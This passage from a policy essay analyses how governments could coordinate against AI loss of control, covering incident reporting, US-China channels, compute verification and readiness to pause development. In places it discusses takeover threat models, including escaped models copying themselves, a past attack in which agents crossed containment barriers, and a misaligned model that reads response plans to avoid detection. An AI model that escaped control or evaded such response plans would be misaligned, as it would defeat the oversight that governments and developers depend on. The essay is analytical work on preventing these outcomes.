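to the player who buys it. When R is 100, that is €0.20, so a player who has used up the cheap chips does better by holding back, although the extra chip would be worth €2 to the whole group. When R is 10, the chip is worth €1.55 and buying it makes sense. The incentive changes at a range of about 16 chips. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. Groups facing a narrow range often avoided the disaster, while those facing a wide one almost never did.

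For AI, uncertainty about the threshold is probably large enough to destroy cooperation, since nobody knows what scale of training or level of ability would be dangerous. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the 2014 result to AI but states that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold also destroys cooperation. The 2012 experiment found that it does not. This is encouraging because governments may not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as they can narrow down where the danger begins. Shared capability evaluations could help them do that.

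An experiment with students playing for a few euros is weak evidence about how governments would behave, and the game favours cooperation more than AI development does in two ways. Players who held back only saved money, whereas a country that races ahead may expect to gain wealth and military power. Players could also give more to make up for others who gave little, but a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. On the other hand, only a few countries and companies lead AI development, and they can meet repeatedly and inspect each other's work.

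### Who could act in late 2026

Several international bodies already work on AI, but they mostly study it.

| Body | Normal work | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Joint tests of models. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but not China | Experts who know each other could compare evidence and repeat a test quickly, but could not order anyone to act |
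| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts review the evidence. The second edition came out in February 2026 | Shared terms and background, but no quick assessment of a new incident |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts write a yearly report | Advice for governments that have few experts of their own |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments discuss AI at scheduled meetings | Very little, unless a meeting happens to be near |
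| US–China incident channel | Direct warnings between the two governments | A fast warning, if someone with authority receives it |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and excluded military AI from their work. The UN Security Council can meet within hours and make binding decisions on military matters, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Contact between the United States and China matters most, because the leading developers are based there. The two countries held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Talks resumed in September 2026 during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue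 the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing could benefit both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China already requires companies to register and test models, and that future advances in safety may come from either country.

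The channel is a promising start, but public statements in mid-November did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". A disagreement about what counts as an incident would be harmful, unlike this difference in names.

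Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent U.S.-China body that would define types of incident, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the regular meetings between the American and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides get something useful from them.

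A channel can still fail when the two sides need it most. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Regular contact between technical staff might survive a political quarrel better than a line between ministers, but only if their superiors allow it.

### Reporting diseases and rating nuclear accidents

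Governments already have rules for warning each other about epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

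- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a report, even if the government is still unsure how bad the event is. WHO can also ask about rumours, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours, but WHO can't punish a country that is late. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

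The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an incident scale that helps governments describe an event once they know about it. The scale runs from 0 to 7, and each step up means roughly ten times the severity. A rating covers harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems, so an event can rate above zero even when nobody is hurt. First ratings may be badly wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 7 a month later.

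AI incidents need both a duty to report them and a common scale for rating them. The attack on Hugging Face caused too little harm to meet California's reporting threshold. Under a test like the one in the health regulations, it might well have qualified as unusual and likely to spread. On a scale like the IAEA's, it could have scored low for harm but higher for the failure of the barriers meant to contain the agents.

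The comparison with disease outbreaks has limits because laboratories in many countries can examine virus samples, but outsiders usually can't examine a closed model. Reporting an AI incident may also reveal how capable a secret model is. Mengesha adds that AI incidents often have no clear category. For example, if a model copied itself outside its developer's control but failed to improve itself, officials might not know how serious that was. A severity scale could start with a few questions investigators can answer, such as whether the model crossed a barrier and whether its developer can account for every copy.

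### A registry of if-then plans

Even a government that receives a clear warning may not know what everyone else will do. Suppose a cloud company plans to shut down a dangerous model when its developer asks, the developer plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait for the developer's report. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but the model keeps running because all three are waiting for someone else to act.

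Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry would reveal such problems in advance. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with changing membership writes a set of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file a plan for each relevant scenario. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they have set aside.
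3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplicated work and actions that depend on someone else moving first.
4. The participants practise their responses. The panel then revises the scenarios using what they learned from the exercises and from real incidents.

The public could read the scenarios, while only the participants and the authority would see the detailed plans. A government could encourage serious plans by giving companies that file good ones better access to public computing or government contracts. Companies might also put down a deposit they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

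Mengesha considers a single global registry unrealistic while rivals distrust each other, and suggests starting within one country, a group of companies or a pair of allies. If the registries used compatible formats, governments could connect them later. A basic version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so it could begin much sooner than a treaty.

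Participants might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges, or treat filing a plan as enough preparation. Announcing plans also may not secure cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, players announced what they would contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. A registry could partly avoid this problem by tying each plan to something observable, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. But a company would still save money by breaking its promise, so the deposits may matter more than the plans. Such penalties would work poorly between rival governments, because neither would let the other decide whether it had to pay.

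The registry would also need good security, because a misaligned model that read the plans could learn which actions would set off a response and avoid them.

### Checking what a rival's computers have done

A country that promises to limit its AI development has to show that it is keeping the promise. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how a country could prove its compliance without giving away its secrets. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers might split training between many small data centres, algorithms might improve rapidly, and armed forces and spies might use AI for secret work.

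The process they describe would run roughly like this:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine the hardware in a data centre, then monitor it for tampering.
2. As the computers work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that correspond to particular code and data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but it shows later whether anyone has changed them.
3. The data centre's owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
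4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and run the other country's secret tests on them.
5. The countries learn whether the work followed the agreed rules but don't see each other's data or tests.

Inspectors might need to test only a sample. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, testing 300 randomly chosen pieces would find at least one violation about 95% of the time.

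The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, which keep data hidden during a computation. Alternatively, new devices added to the network equipment that connects the chips could record commitments about all the traffic. These devices could be simple enough for both countries to inspect, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the devices in as little as several months. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, because companies would also have to replace their old chips.

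Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and the network devices still need research. It is also unclear whether the existing chip features would withstand the most sophisticated attacks. The report estimates which agreements countries could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
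| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies by computer and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is a forecast that depends on governments paying for the work. It also covers only data centres that inspectors know about, so verification would depend on tracking chips and looking for hidden sites too. Human inspectors could start sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting them work alongside a company's staff, question employees and examine equipment. Harack and colleagues agree that countries could set up such checks comparatively quickly but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

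Rivals have developed verification methods together before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but didn't ratify it until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The experiment helped resolve that disagreement. Because the treaty came first, the experiment is weaker evidence that verification methods can create agreement where none exists.

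### Would governments act together in time?

Existing procedures are too slow for a fast takeover. If an escaped model doubled its number of copies every 12 hours, a government that took the full 72 hours allowed by the health regulations would send its warning when there were 64 times as many copies. The Hugging Face attack was over before OpenAI learned of it. Governments would need staff on duty around the clock, with permission agreed in advance to disconnect computers before ministers could meet. The registry would help more in a fast takeover than the UN dialogue. But prearranged action would be useful only while people could still find the copies and control the computers running them.

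Gradual loss of control may never produce an incident to report. An institution that meets on a fixed date, such as the UN dialogue, is better suited to this danger than an emergency line because it meets even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Governments have occasionally agreed to limit harmful competition without a sudden disaster. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum tax on large companies after years of governments competing to offer lower rates. Those talks took years, and many governments see AI as an industry to build up. A yearly meeting could easily turn into promoting faster adoption unless the scientific panel also reported on how dependent countries were becoming on AI.

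In a multipolar race, governments have opposed interests in who wins but share an interest in avoiding accidents. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States also tightened its chip restrictions that week. Even so, Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

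That promise directly addresses the automatic retaliation in Critch's flash war. But under its wording, an officer with 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would count as a human being involved, and governments could disagree about which operations are major. Harack and colleagues also found verification hardest for military AI. The promise may still be useful, because a country that fears an accidental war has its own reasons to keep it.

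Preparation can also do harm. A government could use a rival's warnings to learn about its models, or send false warnings of its own. Sharing tests that show how to draw out a dangerous ability could help a less careful developer. Officials might cite a dialogue as evidence that they are addressing the danger while they delay harder decisions. Exchanges limited to incidents carry less risk than broad technical cooperation, so they are closer to a no-regret measure.

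### Waiting for a disaster

Many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. This view has a lot of historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. According to a Lawfare article, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to give its telegrams to a messenger during the crisis and hope he went straight to the telegraph office. Countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic.

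Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so some coordination can happen before a crisis. They agreed on the incident channel only after the attack, when alarm about AI was growing, so the attack may have helped bring that agreement about. But these contacts demand little of either government, and they don't show that either would accept burdensome limits without a disaster.

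If a disaster makes governments willing to act, preparation still affects what they can do. The 1986 convention came together quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting nuclear accidents, which diplomats could turn into a binding duty while governments were still alarmed. Similarly, officials could draft definitions and notification rules for AI now and adopt them later.

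Work on verification hardware can't wait until after an accident, because it takes five years and governments would have only a few months. If they haven't built the hardware by then, they may have to choose between an agreement they can't check and no agreement. In a fast takeover, there might also be no time to learn from the first serious incident. People who expect cooperation only after a disaster therefore have a strong reason to fund the slowest preparations first.

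## Being ready to pause AI development

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI, and readiness to pause is the ability to order a halt at short notice and enforce it. Governments can prepare for a pause without agreeing that one will be needed, just as diplomats can draft rules for reporting AI accidents without agreeing that a serious accident is likely. Someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake may still want governments to be able to impose one next year. Pacing, which only slows development, needs much of the same preparation.

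### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open can have a value of its own, now called option value. This value arises when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn something relevant soon.

Suppose a town could gain 10 by building on a wetland. Preserving the wetland is worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and a survey next year will show which. On average preservation is worth 9, so building now looks slightly better. But if the town waits for the survey, it can preserve a valuable wetland and build on a worthless one. Even if the delay reduces the gain from building to 9, waiting is worth (9 + 18) / 2 = 13.5 on average. Without the survey, the town would only lose by waiting.

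Building a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off would be at least as hard to undo, and researchers are still learning how dangerous such systems might be. But the town keeps its choice open by doing nothing, whereas companies will go on developing more capable AI unless someone can stop them. Governments would have to pay for the option before they could use it. The net value of readiness is roughly

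V = p w q B − (1 − p) f L − c.

Here p is the chance that people will need a pause, w is the chance that warning comes in time, q is the chance that the pause works, and B is its benefit. A government that can pause AI may also do so needlessly; f is the chance of that, and L is the resulting loss. Finally, c is the cost of getting ready.

With the invented values p = 0.2, q = 0.5, B = 100, f = 0.1, L = 20 and c = 2, readiness is worth 10 − 1.6 − 2 = 6.4 if warning is certain to come in time (w = 1). If the chance of a timely warning is only 10%, readiness is worth 1 − 1.6 − 2 = −2.6. With these values, readiness is worth having only when that chance is above 36%, so a government that prepares to pause but neglects testing may be wasting its money.

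Readiness also fails the strict no-regret test, because with these numbers it produces a loss of 4 if nobody ever needs a pause. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology and puts p at 2% gets a loss of about 3 even with perfect warning. Raising B to 1,000 to reflect how much worse extinction is than other harms turns that loss into a gain of about 6. The case for readiness therefore depends on the stakes as well as the warning.

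Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that many opponents avoid the basic question. If they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to prepare for that, he argues, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for wanting brakes, but it does little to show whether governments can build brakes that work, which Carlsmith considers the harder question.

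### The employees' letter and the government's response

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask it to slow anything down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication. The signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

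The letter separated having the option from using it, which made it easier to sign but also hid a disagreement among signers. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed because he thought failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, with progress still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, another signer at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of hacking incidents when many signers meant the end of humanity.

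The government had already slowed one release informally in June, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September, President Trump dismissed the idea. He allowed that guardrails were possible but said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

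Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that companies worried about their own technology could simply choose to stop. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his remarks in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). The employees' letter had already pointed out that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The evaluators could help with monitoring, but the accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to force a company to pause.

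### Five parts of a working pause

A government that wants to be ready needs:

- a trigger, such as a test result or an incident, that starts the pause
- legal authority to order companies to stop
- monitoring to show whether they have stopped
- enforcement against those that haven't
- terms for resuming development

In the formula, a good trigger raises w, while authority, monitoring and enforcement raise q. Clear terms for resuming development reduce L, because a needless pause does more harm when nobody knows how to end it.

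The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes furthest. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. A council of the United States and China would govern it at first and could admit other states. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

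In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique from Forethought, describes how the delay works. The two governments pause software progress when AI is about to automate its own improvement, but they let computing power keep growing, so developers can get more capability from large models that reason in readable text. Companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

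To deter cheating, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If either country cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centres.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they use their computing power, which they could start doing much sooner. Each company would log every job on its chips, work out which jobs help make AI more capable, and publish independently audited totals. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. A cap on the capability research share would move computing power to customers and safety work. Safety research often improves models too, so Larsen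 and Dean would count work that does both as capability research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his position partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

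*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law that would let the government block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

| | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A | Compute reallocation | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
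| Trigger | Governments sign the treaty | A US–China deal before AI research runs away | None needed; it could start in January 2027 | A much stronger model, or a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Authority | US–China council | US–China deal and a consortium | Company promises, then perhaps law | A new federal law |
| Monitoring | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | Checks on data centres, published algorithms | Company logs and an independent auditor | Mandatory tests, evaluators inside companies |
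| Enforcement | Sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects | Shutdown and destruction of data centres | Public pressure until a law exists | Government power to block training or release |
| Resuming | When people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades | In stages, with superintelligence in 2040 | Development continues under the cap | After the waiting period, unless an agency extends it |

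The terms for resuming development may be the hardest part of a pause to negotiate. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts all progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Inspectors can confirm that a large cluster is idle without learning how anyone's model works, but rival governments might have to share secret algorithms to approve a new model together. They could agree on the halt first and leave approval for later, though the question would soon become urgent if some development continued despite the halt.

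Legal authority may be less of an obstacle within the United States. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation, although more preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. They would start with the simplest rule, a temporary halt in which companies used all their computing power to serve customers. Later rules could reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

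Their preferred final system would limit risk directly, for example by requiring the chance of existential catastrophe to stay below 1% a month. Even that limit is loose, since a company that stayed just below it for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

### How much time the proposals would buy

In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project estimated the delay from a cap, and a third estimated the delay from waiting periods.

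| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |
| 60 to 90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before the same point |
| Six-week delay to one company's next pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |

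An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI takes over AI research. The figures come from models with wide uncertainty, built by people who want stronger measures, and they describe different milestones. But the gap between the largest and smallest figures is too wide for these problems to explain.

Anthropic has adopted the last two measures, the 14-day wait as an experiment. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that six weeks of delay gained only days because the company's research continued in the meantime. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations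 of models separated today's AI from superintelligence, the waits would total 84 days.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that aggressive measures could gain at least a year if governments acted early enough, but concludes that "all bets are off" if an agreement starts during an intelligence explosion. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a stronger agreement. The year would be most useful before a fast takeover had begun. Under this threat model, w and q are linked, because a late warning also makes the pause less likely to work.

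### Rivals who keep going

Kratsios suggests that worried companies should stop by themselves, but they face the problem named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by continuing whatever the others do. In Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, one company bore much of the burden of a slowdown and the world got little of the benefit. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Lifland estimates that it delayed the danger by only two or three days.

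Unilateral steps can still persuade others to follow. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, though, so this doesn't show that companies would match a halt. Amodei also asked for a waiver of antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. Verified disclosures would help by showing each company that the others had kept their promises.

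Governments face the same problem with each other. A pause by the United States alone would last only until a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, Scher and colleagues think developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. Amodei considers a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. If a Chinese developer were six months behind and half its speed came from copying American work, it would need a year to catch up with American companies that had paused. Anthropic's reports of distillation by Chinese laboratories suggest some copying, but nobody knows how much of the laboratories' progress depends on it.

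Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei puts less weight on an agreement with China, and Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to make the risk very small. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A domestic slowdown could provide the year or two Amodei asks for, but not the many years Lifland thinks researchers need.

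### A pause that breaks down

Another objection is that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so AI capabilities could jump suddenly if the pause ended. Forethought calculates that under Plan A total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year would last about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and the same process would last less than a day. A country that broke the deal could also use all the algorithms the consortium had banned.

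The formula for the value of readiness assumes that a failed pause does no harm. If a failed pause does extra harm H, the value of readiness falls by p w (1 − q) H. With the earlier numbers and perfect warning, readiness stops being worthwhile once H exceeds 64.

Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centres, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Retaliation would also have to destroy the factories that could quickly replace the chips, and much of the economy with them.

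Forethought tentatively prefers to limit chips first and let software improve slowly, because this keeps more options open. Governments can build more chips later, but they will be reluctant to destroy a huge build-up they have already allowed. The drawbacks are that software advances leak more easily to secret projects, and that smaller models may need to reason in ways people can't read.

A treaty that also bans research, like MIRI's, leaves fewer new algorithms for a cheater to use. But such a ban is hard to enforce, and Carlsmith warns that any computing power that escapes the limits becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Suppose a secret project has 1% of the computing power of today's largest project, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. In a little over four years, it could match what the largest project can do today. Long pauses therefore need limits that tighten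 over time, or alignment research that succeeds before the limits stop working.

### Who decides when to pause

A government that can stop a training run could abuse that power by stopping a company it dislikes or letting a favoured one continue. Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint include concentrating power and giving an advantage to authoritarian governments. Such abuse would make needless pauses more likely. If f rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in the invented example, readiness would be worth nothing even with perfect warning.

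Recent events make this a practical concern. Staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The June request to OpenAI also shows officials deciding case by case who could use a model.

Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland and colleagues admit that their own plan for risk limits would be vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A fixed cap on research computing power is cruder but leaves officials less to decide, and an auditor can apply the same number to every company. It would still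 need an expiry date or regular renewal votes, because a temporary measure could otherwise become permanent.

### AI that people already depend on

None of the four proposals would do much about dependence on AI already in use, and MIRI's treaty deliberately allows that use to continue. A commenter on Plan A would also let widely deployed models keep running because they probably won't cause a loss of control. Leaving them running is reasonable if the threat is a takeover by a future model, but it doesn't address a gradual loss of control through today's models.

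Larsen and Dean's plan could even speed up that loss. In their illustration, the share of a company's computing power used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. More supply would probably make AI cheaper to use, which would give employers more reason to automate.

A pause could still help indirectly, since institutions would have to adapt to one generation of models instead of several. Amodei mentions that it would give the public time to decide how people use AI. But with no clear incident to trigger a pause, w would be low. People would also need to be able to withdraw AI from work it already does, which gets more expensive every year as trained staff leave and offices close. Rules that keep some of those staff in their jobs would preserve this ability better than any limit on AI training.

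### More than two powers

Competitors have the most to gain from a shared pause because it lets them stop without falling behind, but each additional competitor makes the pause harder to keep. Plan A's threat of destruction is simplest with two sides. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up and kept some data centres within American reach and others within China's. The United States could no longer stop Europe on its own and would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach. China and Europe might also cheat together.

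A halt to development would also leave existing military systems connected and automated companies in business, so Critch's flash war and the Production Web could both happen without anyone breaking it. Forethought raises the possibility of having AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval, because leaders might hesitate to order the strikes. A false alarm could then start a war much like the one in Critch's story.

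## Assumptions hidden in claims of robustness

A pause works only if a warning comes in time, and a disclosure law works only if someone acts on what companies disclose. People who call a measure robust often don't state such conditions. Luuk, for example, recommends restricting what AI agents can know and do "at any capability level", although these restrictions offer less protection when the work is purely digital.

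### Testing a measure with a story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, proposes a way to find unstated assumptions. Supporters of a measure write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and see where they get stuck. The method works roughly like this:

1. Describe how events would probably go without the measure.
2. Add the measure and find the first decision it changes.
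3. Ask what happens next. Each company, government and AI system should do whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.
4. Mark every point where the story needs someone to ignore their interests, or needs a technology that doesn't exist yet.
5. Change those points one at a time. For example, what if alignment is harder than expected, or China has time to build its own chip industry?

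The essay applies this to liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between possibly losing control of Agent-4 and giving up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some earlier risky releases, but it would hardly affect this choice.

Liability deters a company only if courts will still be working after the disaster. In an invented example, continuing a project is worth $5 billion to a company and carries a 10% chance of a disaster causing $100 billion in damages. If the courts are certain to survive, the company expects to pay $10 billion, so it should stop. If they have only a 1% chance of surviving, it expects to pay $0.1 billion, so it should continue. Liability therefore works better against terrorists' misuse of AI, which would usually leave the courts standing, than against an AI takeover. It would do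 little in Critch's Production Web, where harm is hard to prove.

Someone could reply that liability is meant to solve only part of the problem. The essay accepts this and suggests a different test for partial measures. Supporters should find a scenario in which the measure changes the outcome, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their original story to get there.

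The AI Futures Project found a fault in its own plans while preparing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI became a superhuman programmer. Its staff noticed that much of the technology for verifying the agreement would not exist by then, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

A scenario can also mislead the people who write it. Psychologists have found that people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them, and writing a scenario in detail has that effect. Yet each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the steps before them, have only a 35% chance of all happening. AI Futures Project calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and writes several with different starting points. This is sensible, but it helps only if the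 scenarios cover different threat models.

One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump don't reliably act in their countries' interests, so a story in which everyone does may be unrealistic. The essay allows irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

### Progress without sudden jumps

Many measures assume that dangerous abilities will develop gradually enough for people to notice and respond. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly assumes that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs grow gradually. The plan allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, limited to narrow abilities, and smaller than a leap from complete failure at a task to reliable success.

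The evidence for this is fairly good. One study cited by Shah and colleagues predicted scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Individual tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. In the two cases they describe, the new model used about ten times as much compute as the previous one.

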